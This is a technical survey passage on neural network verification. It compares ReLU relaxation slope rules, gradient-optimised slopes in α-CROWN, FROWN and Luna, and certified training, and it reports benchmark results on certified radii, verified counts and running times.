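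DeepPoly's large CIFAR-10 network and the seven-layer network in CROWN's tests share an architecture taken from Weng and colleagues. On CROWN's network, the minimum-area rule raised the average ℓ∞ radius against the runner-up class from 0.00119 to 0.00148, a gain of 24%. DeepPoly used an ε of 0.001, slightly below both averages, so a moderate gain in radius can move many images across that threshold. The comparison is approximate because the two networks may have different weights.

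Singh and colleagues also measured the share of hidden neurons that were unstable, meaning their computed range included both negative and positive values. DeepPoly left fewer unstable neurons than DeepZ on the small and medium MNIST networks. The two verifiers compute the same ranges for the first hidden layer, before any relaxation is applied, so the reduction must come from later layers. This is direct evidence that part of the minimum-area rule's advantage comes from tighter l and u.

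The results are closer on convolutional networks that Singh and colleagues trained with DiffAI, a method that includes proven bounds in the training loss. The table below covers the larger of these networks.

| DiffAI-trained network | ε | DeepZ | DeepPoly |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, 34,688 hidden units | 0.1 | 97% | 97% |
| MNIST, 34,688 hidden units | 0.2 | 79% | 78% |
| MNIST, 34,688 hidden units | 0.3 | 37% | 43% |
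| MNIST, 88,500 hidden units | 0.1 | 97% | 97% |
| CIFAR-10, 62,464 hidden units | 0.006 | 50% | 52% |
| CIFAR-10, 62,464 hidden units | 0.008 | 33% | 40% |

On a smaller DiffAI-trained MNIST network, DeepZ verified slightly more images than DeepPoly for ε up to 0.10, but at ε = 0.12 it verified 53% and DeepPoly verified 70%. A small CIFAR-10 network showed the same reversal, with DeepZ slightly ahead at ε = 0.008 and DeepPoly ahead at ε = 0.012. Singh and colleagues' statement that DeepPoly is always more precise on their benchmarks is therefore too strong.

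DeepZ may have the lead because DiffAI fits the weights to a zonotope analysis, which DeepZ also uses. The evidence for this is weak, because with at most 100 images per network, a difference of one percentage point is at most one image, and DeepZ loses its lead at larger ε.

Running times in these experiments are a poor measure of how much computation a slope rule needs. DeepZ was up to 2.5 times as fast as Fast-Lin on the small MNIST network, although both proved the same properties. DeepPoly was faster than either, even though it cannot share one set of coefficients between its upper and lower bounds. On the convolutional networks, DeepPoly was slower than DeepZ, averaging 61 seconds against 7 on the 34,688-unit MNIST network at ε = 0.2. Singh and colleagues attribute this to zonotopes making better use of the sparse connections in convolutional layers.

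### Comparisons with the zero and identity slopes

Lyu and colleagues tested the zero slope on every unstable neuron, and it beat the minimum-area rule mainly on IBP-trained networks. The CROWN and DeepPoly experiments don't apply either the zero slope or the identity slope to every unstable neuron.

None of these experiments compares all four rules on the same networks, and none uses the identity slope at every unstable neuron. The missing results can't be inferred from the existing ones. For example, if the minimum-area rule beats both the parallel and the zero slope on normally trained networks, either of those two could still be second. Based on the one-neuron examples, the parallel slope might fall between the zero slope and the minimum-area rule on IBP-trained networks, since it limits how far a neuron's lower bound can drop, but these experiments don't test that prediction.

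auto_LiRPA would make such a test straightforward, because its five settings change the lower slope and leave the network, the box and the query alone. A full test would have two parts. Holding every hidden neuron's l and u fixed would measure the direct effect of the slopes on the output bound. Recomputing l and u with each rule would then add the indirect effect through later layers.

### Slopes in certified training

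Certified training extends IBP training to other proven bounds. If the loss uses linear bounds, the slope rule affects both the weights and the final proof.

*On the Paradox of Certified Training* (2021), by Jovanović and co-authors, proves that with a perfect optimiser, training with a relaxation that is tighter on every network would certify at least as many inputs as training with a looser one. The tighter relaxation certifies at least as many inputs with any given weights, including the weights that are best for the looser one.

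Actual training does not follow this pattern. The same paper finds that training with hBox, a relaxation strictly tighter than IBP, gives worse certified robustness than training with IBP. *Gaussian Loss Smoothing Enables Certified Training with Tight Convex Relaxations* (2024) reports that training with IBP also gives higher certified accuracy than training with DeepPoly, as well as higher accuracy on unaltered inputs. Jovanović (2022), in *Why Tighter Convex Relaxations Harm Certified Training*, observes that most leading methods at the time relied on IBP.

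The hBox result is stronger evidence than the DeepPoly result that tightness is not the only factor. The theorem requires one relaxation to be tighter than the other on every network. The zero slope meets this requirement in a weak sense because it is never looser than IBP, but the minimum-area rule can be looser. DeepPoly's poor training results could therefore come partly from loose bounds on the networks that training produces.

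Jovanović and co-authors attribute the paradox to two other properties, continuity and sensitivity. A relaxation is continuous if small changes in the weights never make the bound jump. *Gaussian Loss Smoothing Enables Certified Training with Tight Convex Relaxations* describes sensitivity as a proxy for the number of local minima in the loss. Tighter relaxations tend to be less continuous and more sensitive, which makes it hard for gradient-based training to find good weights.

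The fixed slope rules differ in continuity. Let

y = ReLU(x + b)

where x lies between −1 and 1 and b is a weight that training can adjust. The pre-activation ranges from b − 1 to b + 1, so the neuron is unstable when b is between −1 and 1. The following table gives the proven lower bound on y for several values of b.

| Lower slope | b = −1.1 | b = −0.9 | b = −0.1 | b = 0.1 | b = 0.9 | b = 1.1 |
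|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| zero | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0.1 |
| identity | 0 | −1.9 | −1.1 | −0.9 | −0.1 | 0.1 |
| parallel | 0 | −0.095 | −0.495 | −0.495 | −0.095 | 0.1 |
| minimum-area | 0 | 0 | 0 | −0.9 | −0.1 | 0.1 |

The identity slope makes the bound jump at b = −1, where the neuron changes from always inactive to unstable and its lower line changes from 0 to z. The minimum-area rule avoids this jump but causes another at b = 0, where u = |l|.

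The zero slope causes no jump in this table, but it can cause one at the other end of the unstable range, where the lower line changes from 0 to z. For the query ReLU(x + b) − (x + b), the zero slope gives a lower bound of −1.9 at b = 0.9, while at b = 1.1 the neuron is always active and the bound is 0. The parallel slope causes no jump at either end or in the middle, because u/(u − l) rises gradually from 0 to 1 across the unstable range. IBP's bounds also change continuously, since they depend only on ReLU(l) and ReLU(u).

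A jump can mislead gradient-based training. Suppose the goal is to raise the lower bound on y under the minimum-area rule, starting from b = 0.1. Near this point the bound is b − 1, so gradient ascent increases b. Moving b slightly below 0 would raise the bound from −0.9 to 0, but the gradient at 0.1 does not reflect the jump.

With the parallel slope, the bound is continuous, but the result of training still depends on the starting value of b. While the neuron is unstable, the bound is (b² − 1)/2, which is lowest at b = 0. If b starts above 0, training increases it and can eventually reach positive bounds. If b starts below 0, training decreases it until the neuron is always inactive, then stops at a bound of 0.

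Jovanović and co-authors also tried modifying existing relaxations and found that improving one property often worsened another. The parallel slope has a similar trade-off. It removes the minimum-area rule's jump but gave smaller certified radii in CROWN's tests.

Gaussian smoothing replaces the loss at each setting of the weights with its average over random nearby settings. In the example above, adding noise with a standard deviation of 0.1 to b would turn the minimum-area rule's jump into a gradual fall. The average bound would be about −0.15 at b = −0.1, −0.46 at b = 0 and −0.73 at b = 0.1. After smoothing, the gradient at b = 0.1 would push training towards a smaller b, where the bound is better on the other side of the jump.

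According to Tang, CROWN-IBP also uses lines that minimise the relaxation's area. Its slopes cannot widen the hidden neurons' ranges [l, u], because IBP computes those without them. But the ranges still determine the slopes, so a small change in the weights can move a neuron past u = |l| and make the output bound, and therefore the loss, jump.

How much these jumps harm training is uncertain. IBP, hBox and DeepPoly differ in more than their lower slopes, so comparing them does not isolate the effect of the jump at u = |l|. Training the same network twice, once with the minimum-area rule and once with a similar but continuous rule such as the squared-error slope, would test this more directly.

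### Perturbation size and the balance of u against |l|

The reported results of these experiments don't include how u compares with |l| across a network's unstable neurons, so any link between this balance and the best rule rests on theory. The areas and largest errors at a single neuron suggest that the minimum-area rule has its clearest advantage when most ranges are lopsided.

Larger perturbations make the range of each unstable neuron in the first hidden layer more balanced around zero. If a pre-activation is 0.1 at the centre of the box and can move by 0.2 either way, it ranges from −0.1 to 0.3, and u is three times |l|. Doubling ε widens the range to −0.3 to 0.5, and the ratio falls to about 1.7. But a larger ε also makes more neurons unstable, and their ranges are very lopsided at first. The layer's unstable neurons may therefore not become more balanced overall until most of the layer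 is unstable.

On the DiffAI-trained networks, the minimum-area rule did better than the parallel slope at the larger values of ε. In CROWN's tests, its gain was usually higher for rival classes with larger certified radii. Larger perturbations therefore do not consistently favour the parallel slope. This may be because a larger perturbation leaves more unstable neurons, whose errors can accumulate through later layers, and the minimum-area rule can remove some of that error by switching to the zero slope.

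Tang also concludes that tightness can depend heavily on the configuration of the trained network. The analysis bounds the error in terms of the weights, the number of layers and the vertical distance between parallel lines. It covers IBP and Fast-Lin but not the minimum-area rule, whose lines are not parallel. It therefore cannot be used to predict which networks get tighter bounds from that rule than from the parallel slope. Recording l and u for every unstable neuron alongside each rule's output bound would directly test the connection between a network's configuration and each rule's tightness.

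## Choosing slopes by the output bound they produce

A verifier can try several slopes on the actual query, compare the output bounds and keep the best one, so there is no need to predict which slopes suit a network.

### Keeping the best of several bounds

The version that needs the least computation back-substitutes the same query once for each fixed rule and keeps the highest lower bound. Every rule gives a valid lower bound on F, so the highest one is valid too. Trying four rules takes about four times as long as using one.

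Trying both the zero and identity slopes is enough to prove the classification in the three-class example, where the two margins needed opposite slopes.

Trying more slopes reduces the error further. For ReLU(x) − cx with x between −1 and 1 and c between 0 and 1, the true minimum is 0, and a slope of α gives a lower bound of −|α − c|. The best bound from the zero, parallel and identity slopes is at most 0.25 too low, and trying 11 evenly spaced slopes from 0 to 1 reduces this to at most 0.05.

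The verifier can also average the results of different rules before it minimises over the box. Each rule gives a linear expression in the inputs that never exceeds F. An average of these expressions never exceeds F either, and its minimum can be higher than any of theirs. For ReLU(x) − ½x on [−1, 1], the zero slope gives −½x and the identity slope gives ½x. Each has a minimum of −½, but their average is 0, which is the exact bound.

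Neither approach helps when neurons with identical ranges need different slopes. For ReLU(x₁) + ReLU(x₂) − x₂, every rule that gives both neurons the same slope gives a lower bound of only −1, and so does any average of the resulting expressions. Trying slopes 0 and 1 at each neuron would find the exact bound, but 20 neurons have more than a million combinations.

### Gradient steps in α-CROWN

α-CROWN gives every unstable neuron its own slope and adjusts all the slopes together. Le, Duong and colleagues (2026), in *Neural Network Verification for Deep Joint Source-Channel Coding*, write it out as a short algorithm, which they use to verify a network that reconstructs images sent by radio. For a lower bound, the procedure is:

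1. Run CROWN with the minimum-area rule and use its slopes as starting values.
2. Back-substitute the query with the current slopes and minimise over the box.
3. Compute the gradient, which is the rate at which the bound changes with each slope.
4. Move every slope a small distance in the direction that raises the bound.
5. Clip the slopes to the range from 0 to 1, so that −0.2 becomes 0 and 1.3 becomes 1.
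6. Repeat from step 2 a fixed number of times and keep the highest bound.

Le and colleagues describe DeepPoly as the special case with no gradient steps.

Let x* be the corner of the input box where the current linear expression is lowest. In a network with one hidden layer, if neuron j has a positive coefficient wⱼ in the query, the gradient of the bound with respect to the neuron's slope is wⱼzⱼ, where zⱼ is its pre-activation at x*. A gradient step therefore raises the slope if the neuron is on at x* and lowers it if the neuron is off. A fixed rule uses only the two ends of the neuron's range, whereas the gradient depends on the input that currently determines the bound.

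This example runs two steps of the search on the query ReLU(x) − ½x, with x between −1 and 1. The slope starts at 1, and each step moves it by 0.3 times the gradient.

| Stage | Slope α | Linear expression | Lowest at | Proven bound | Gradient |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| start | 1 | 0.5x | x = −1 | −0.5 | −1 |
| after step 1 | 0.7 | 0.2x | x = −1 | −0.2 | −1 |
| after step 2 | 0.4 | −0.1x | x = 1 | −0.1 | 1 |

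A third step of the same size would return the slope to 0.7 and the bound to −0.2, and the search would then alternate between slopes of 0.4 and 0.7. Smaller steps solve this problem. A third step of 0.1 instead of 0.3 would bring the slope to 0.5 and make the bound exact. The tool in *The Luna Bound Propagator for Formal Analysis of Neural Networks* shrinks its steps after every iteration, partly for this reason.

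A step can loosen the bound, so keeping the highest bound is safer than keeping the last one. The pseudocode of Le and colleagues returns the last bound, which in this example would be −0.2 after a third full step.

Every bound computed during the optimization is valid, since any slope from 0 to 1 gives a valid lower line. A wrong gradient or a badly chosen step size can make the bound loose but not invalid. The verifier can stop after one step, or when it runs out of time, and still use the current bound. It can also stop once the bound becomes positive, because the property is then proven.

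This safety depends on the clipping. The minimum of ReLU(x) + x for x between −1 and 1 is −1. A slope of −1 would turn the query into −x + x, which is 0 everywhere, so the verifier would wrongly conclude that the query is never negative.

Another way to keep slopes within their limits is to write each one as an S-shaped function of a parameter that can take any value, as Kern, Antal and colleagues (2026) do in *Shifting-based Optimizable Linear Relaxations for General Activation Functions*. This made their search less sensitive to step size for activations other than ReLU. For a ReLU, the slope would be α = 1/(1 + e^(−θ)), which changes with θ at the rate α(1 − α). This rate is 0 when α is 0 or 1, which are the minimum-area rule's starting values, so the starting slopes would have to be moved slightly inwards before the search could make progress, a step that clipping doesn't need.

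*Fastened CROWN* (2020) introduced FROWN, an earlier gradient search of the same kind. FROWN keeps CROWN's upper line for each unstable ReLU and searches over lower slopes from 0 to 1, bringing any slope that leaves this range back into it. For S-shaped activations, it also searches over the upper lines. It runs a separate search for each neuron it bounds, so an early neuron can have different slopes in different searches.

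### Separate or shared slopes

Separate slopes let each query have its own best relaxation, but they take more memory and computation. For wide CIFAR-10 networks, FROWN searches over groups of neurons instead of one neuron at a time. A setting controls how much tightness the user gives up for speed.

When several queries share slopes, the verifier also needs a single objective to maximise. Kern and colleagues use the sum of the bounds of all the properties they want to prove. For the two margins in the three-class example, a shared slope of α gives bounds of 0.4 − α and α − 0.6. Their sum is −0.2 for every α between 0 and 1, so the gradient is 0 and the search never changes α. With separate slopes, the search can maximise each bound independently and raise both to 0.4.

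Luna runs separate searches for the lower and upper output bounds. It also records where each back-substitution started, so a neuron can have one slope when Luna bounds the third layer and another when it bounds the output.

### Fixed or optimised hidden ranges

A search can hold the hidden ranges l and u at the values from the first CROWN run, or recompute them with new slopes at every step. Holding them fixed takes much less computation. In a network with 10 hidden layers, back-substituting an output query goes through 10 ReLU layers. Recomputing the hidden ranges adds 45 more: one for the second hidden layer, two for the third, and so on up to nine for the tenth. Each of these substitutions also handles up to two expressions per neuron, whereas the output may need only one.

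The extra work can help when a loose range makes a stable neuron look unstable. Take the earlier query y − x, where y = ReLU(ReLU(x)) and x is between −1 and 2. Its true maximum is 1, but the minimum-area rule gives an upper bound of 5/3. Both ReLUs use their upper lines in this query, so changing the lower slopes doesn't change this bound if the ranges are held fixed.

The inner neuron's lower slope α does affect the outer neuron's range, which is −α to 2. The resulting upper bound on y − x is

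1 + 2α/(2 + α)

At α = 1, the upper bound is 5/3 and its gradient is 4/9. The search moves α against the gradient to tighten the bound. With a step size of 1, α falls to 5/9 and the bound to about 1.43. The next step would take α to about −0.06, so the search clips it to 0. The outer neuron is then stable, and the bound is exactly 1.

Luna optimises the hidden ranges in this way, changing their slopes only insofar as they affect the output bound. *The Luna Bound Propagator for Formal Analysis of Neural Networks* considers adding a reward for tight hidden ranges but argues against it, because the slopes that give one neuron its tightest range may not give the tightest output bound. Balancing this reward against the output bound would also require a weight that suits every network.

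During a gradient search, Luna keeps the old limit on a hidden range when the new slopes would give a looser one. Small changes to those slopes then have no effect on the output, so their gradient would be 0 and they could stay at poor values indefinitely. Luna therefore computes the gradient as if it had used the new limit.

### Several layers make the search harder

The bound need not be concave in the slopes once a network has several hidden layers. Take a lower bound on ReLU(ReLU(x)) with x between −1 and 2, and fix the outer neuron's range at −1 to 2. If the inner slope is α₁ and the outer slope is α₂, back-substitution gives α₁α₂x, whose minimum is −α₁α₂. The slope pairs (0, 1) and (1, 0) both give the exact bound of 0, but their midpoint (½, ½) gives −¼. A concave function cannot be lower at the midpoint than at both ends. Optimising the hidden ranges complicates the problem further,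 because the slopes then change the upper lines too.

*Fastened CROWN* proves that the problem is generally non-convex for networks with more than two layers. A gradient search can therefore stop at slopes that no small change improves, even though a better combination exists. The starting slopes, the step size and the number of steps can affect the result.

### The triangle limit

With the hidden ranges fixed, the best slopes give the same bound as a linear program that uses the triangle relaxation for every unstable neuron and treats stable neurons exactly. For one hidden layer, this follows from the minimax theorem. The same argument applies to deeper networks, working backwards through the layers.

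In the last hidden layer, the best slopes give the lowest value of the query over all pre-activations that the earlier relaxations allow. ReLUs with positive coefficients remain exact, and those with negative coefficients are replaced by their upper lines, as in the linear program. This leaves a linear query on the previous layer, so the same argument applies to each earlier layer, back to the inputs. The argument requires separate slopes for each query. It also requires hidden ranges that contain every value the relaxation allows, as ranges from IBP or back-substitution do.

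No choice of slopes can overcome this limit. Salman and colleagues prove that it applies equally to methods that relax each activation directly and to methods that work with a dual problem. Tighter bounds require other techniques, such as splitting the problem or relaxing several neurons together.

Optimising the hidden ranges can still give a tighter bound than the linear program if the program uses the old ranges. In the query y − x above, the old range of the outer neuron is −1 to 2. At x = −1, the triangle relaxation allows the inner neuron to output 0 and the outer neuron to output ⅔, so the linear program allows y − x to reach 5/3. Optimising the slopes gives a bound of 1 because it first establishes that the outer neuron's input is never negative. With the new range, the linear program would also give a bound of 1.

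Solving linear programs for every hidden range as well, layer by layer, gives a tighter limit. Slope optimisation cannot beat it, because each linear program gives a range at least as narrow as any slopes can. Salman and colleagues used more than 22 CPU-years to compute the best bounds possible with this kind of relaxation on MNIST and CIFAR-10 networks. The certified radii were only slightly larger than those from Wong and Kolter's method, which uses the parallel slope. The smallest perturbations found by an attack were still 1.5 to 5 times as large as the certified radii. On those networks, most of the gap between the certified radii and the attack results would therefore remain under any choice of slopes.

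α-CROWN builds its lines over a box, which gives each neuron's pre-activation in a layer a separate range. In *Affine-Image Propagation for Tight and Scalable Neural Network Verification*, Chiu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) attribute α-CROWN's remaining looseness to this box. They show that some choice of slopes gives the exact minimum of a layer's query over the box, so the lines need not add any looseness there.

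This result is weaker than it may seem, because over a box the zero slope is always such a choice, and it gives the IBP bound. Other slopes are useful because the pre-activations a network can produce usually fill only part of the box. The search uses this when it continues back to the inputs, but its lines must still be valid over the whole box.

The loss can be large when the perturbation limit uses the ℓ2 norm. The inputs then form a ball, and the corners of the smallest box around a ball in n dimensions are √n times as far from the centre as the ball's surface, or 28 times as far in 784 dimensions. Chiu and colleagues replace the box with a closer description of the layer and optimise the lines over that. They report 17% to 57.5% higher verified accuracy than earlier methods on five networks, although the change of slopes accounts for only part of this gain.

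### Measured gains on ReLU networks

FROWN's experiments compare optimised slopes with the minimum-area rule and the linear program on ReLU networks. The linear program keeps both lower lines at every unstable neuron and computes the hidden ranges. The table below gives the average gain over CROWN in ℓ∞ certified radius, and the running time per image or data point. The first two networks diagnose faults in electric motors.

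| Network | FROWN gain | Linear program gain | FROWN time | Linear program time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Motor faults, 4 layers of 20 | 11.3% | 12.4% | 0.35 s | 0.96 s |
| Motor faults, 12 layers of 20 | 25.1% | 37.3% | 4.4 s | 9.5 s |
| MNIST, 5 layers of 20 | 6.5% | 9.9% | 1.3 s | 11.9 s |
| MNIST, 20 layers of 20 | 30.8% | 33.8% | 43 s | 199 s |
| MNIST, 5 layers of 100 | 5.9% | 6.6% | 10 s | 446 s |
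| MNIST, 7 layers of 100 | 7.1% | not finished | 45 s | over 10,000 s |

On the five networks where both methods finished, FROWN achieved about two thirds to nine tenths of the linear program's gain. Among networks of the same width, its gain was larger on deeper ones, as one would expect if poor slopes in early layers loosen the ranges of later ones.

The pattern was less regular on CIFAR-10 networks with 2,048 neurons per layer, which were too large for the linear program. The ℓ∞ radius was larger than CROWN's by 4.1% with four layers, 1.0% with six and 8.8% with eight, but the average ℓ2 radius on the six-layer network was 0.6% smaller. A verifier that also computed CROWN's bound and kept the higher of the two would avoid most such losses.

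These gains are relative to the minimum-area rule, so they add to that rule's advantage over the parallel slope. They are about as large as that advantage on the small deep networks and mostly smaller on the wide ones.

### Luna on competition benchmarks

Luna's developers more recently compared their tool with auto_LiRPA's version of α-CROWN on 11 benchmarks from the 2025 edition of VNN-COMP, an annual competition for neural network verifiers. Both tools took 20 gradient steps with the same initial step size. The results show how long optimisation takes and how much the details of the search matter, but not how much optimisation improves the bounds, because neither tool was run with fixed slopes.

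On a GPU, both tools finished every instance within the 300-second limit. Luna's average time ranged from 2.3 seconds on a set of sentence classifiers to 14.5 seconds on a benchmark with up to 67 million weights. The averages for auto_LiRPA ranged from 7.7 to 25.4 seconds. Part of the difference is start-up time, which was 0.53 seconds for Luna and about 4.8 seconds for auto_LiRPA on two tiny networks.

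The computing time was more noticeable on a CPU. On a benchmark of CIFAR-100 image classifiers, Luna finished 170 of 200 instances and auto_LiRPA finished 100. On the instances that both finished, Luna took 45 seconds on average and auto_LiRPA took 137.

Luna and auto_LiRPA search over the same kind of relaxation but did not always produce the same bounds. On the GPU, Luna's average output range was narrower than auto_LiRPA's on six benchmarks, equal at the reported precision on four, and wider on one. The largest relative difference was on a benchmark of networks that approximate controllers, where the average width was 43.44 for Luna and 48.35 for auto_LiRPA. How a tool handles hidden ranges and gradients can therefore change the average width by about 10%, even with the same number of steps.

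*The Luna Bound Propagator for Formal Analysis of Neural Networks* looks more closely at ACAS Xu, a set of small networks for avoiding aircraft collisions. The tools differed most on two properties whose competing outputs are very close. The paper suggests that gradients are small there, so minor differences in the calculation lead the tools to different local optima. That explanation is consistent with the bound not being concave, but the experiment does not test it directly.

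### Counts before and after optimisation

Kern and colleagues compare α-CROWN with their own method, SLiR, by reporting how many images each verified before and after optimisation. SLiR can choose any slope for a line and then shifts the line until it is valid. None of the tested networks uses ReLU. Their activations include the S-shaped sigmoid and tanh as well as ELU, GELU, Swish and LiSHT, and the search adjusts both upper and lower lines.

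Each row of the table covers 100 test images, and the times are totals. The optimised versions took 20 gradient steps for the lower output bounds and 20 for the upper ones, on four CPU cores.

| Network | Method | Verified before | Verified after | Time before | Time after |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, sigmoid | α-CROWN | 27 | 33 | 16 s | 3,185 s |
| MNIST, sigmoid | SLiR | 29 | 33 | 205 s | 4,966 s |
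| MNIST, tanh | α-CROWN | 10 | 20 | 19 s | 3,579 s |
| MNIST, tanh | SLiR | 16 | 21 | 201 s | 4,953 s |
| MNIST, ELU | SLiR | 62 | 64 | 200 s | 4,730 s |
| MNIST, GELU | α-CROWN | 64 | 70 | 7 s | 3,488 s |
| MNIST, GELU | SLiR | 72 | 75 | 647 s | 5,794 s |
| MNIST, Swish | SLiR | 76 | 76 | 567 s | 5,860 s |
| CIFAR-10, GELU | SLiR | 20 | 21 | 466 s | 17,880 s |

Optimisation helped most where the starting lines were poor, so the measured gain partly reflects the quality of the fixed rule that set those lines. On the tanh network, optimisation let α-CROWN verify 10 more images and SLiR 5 more, and the two finished with almost the same count. SLiR starts from lines that nearly minimise the area, and on the GELU network it verified more images before optimisation than α-CROWN did afterwards.

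The gap was even wider on an MNIST network with LiSHT activations. α-CROWN verified none of the images before optimisation and 9 afterwards, while SLiR verified 81 before and 86 afterwards. α-CROWN has no relaxation designed for LiSHT, so it breaks the function into simpler operations and relaxes each one. This loosened the bounds, and twenty optimisation steps could not make up for it.

For α-CROWN, the search took about 200 times as long as the first pass on the sigmoid network and about 500 times as long on the GELU one. The last few proofs can take a long time: on the sigmoid network, α-CROWN took almost an hour to verify six more images. These ratios may not carry over to ReLU networks or GPUs.

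On the CIFAR-10 GELU network, an attack failed on 60 images. SLiR verified 20 of these before optimisation and 21 afterwards, leaving 39 undecided. Kern and colleagues suggest that optimisation may have helped less on CIFAR-10 than on MNIST because the pre-activation ranges were narrower, leaving fewer slopes to choose from. For an unstable ReLU, the allowed slopes always run from 0 to 1, so this explanation would not apply in the same form.

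### Preparing slopes in advance

Computing slopes before verification can avoid the search. Kern and colleagues also test an example-guided method by Paulsen and others, which uses machine learning to prepare relaxations for a given activation function. At run time, the method looks up lines for each neuron's range and uses plain intervals if it has not prepared for that range.

It took 115 to 183 seconds for 100 images on the MNIST networks with GELU and Swish activations, and verified 70 and 74 of them. It verified nearly as many as SLiR did before optimisation (72 and 76), in less than a third of the time. With LiSHT, however, it verified only 11 images, compared with SLiR's 81.

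The prepared lines depend on the neuron's range but not on the query, so they have the same basic limitation as the minimum-area rule. To avoid this limitation, a predictor for ReLU slopes would need information about the later weights. An inaccurate prediction would not affect soundness, because the predicted slope could be clipped to between 0 and 1.

### When a fixed rule is enough

Many queries can be verified without searching for better slopes. Of the 33 images that α-CROWN verified on the sigmoid network, 27 were already verified with the starting lines. Running the fixed rule first and optimising only where it fails gives the same proofs in less time. Li and colleagues recommend a similar order for whole verifiers, which would first try an attack, then compute bounds once, and subdivide the input region only if both steps are inconclusive.

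A fixed rule also suits verifiers that split the input region into many small boxes. The α,β-CROWN verifier can bound tens of thousands of these boxes at once on a GPU, and one back-substitution takes about as long as an ordinary gradient computation. Twenty gradient steps on one box need at least 20 back-substitutions, which could instead bound 20 smaller boxes. For ReLU(x) − ½x, splitting the range at x = 0 makes the neuron stable on both sides, so two back-substitutions, one per side, prove the exact bound with any slope rule.

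Input subdivision works best with few inputs, as in many control problems. Halving the range of each pixel in an MNIST image once would produce 2^784 boxes, so a verifier cannot rely on subdivision there, and better slopes matter more.

As a compromise, the verifier can optimise the slopes on a large box and reuse them on its parts, which avoids a new search for each part. If it also keeps the ranges from the large box, the linear expression computed there remains valid on each part. The minimum of that expression over a smaller box is at least as high, so the bound cannot get worse.

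Searching over lower slopes cannot improve a bound that uses only upper lines, such as the upper bound on s₁ + s₂ in the first worked example.
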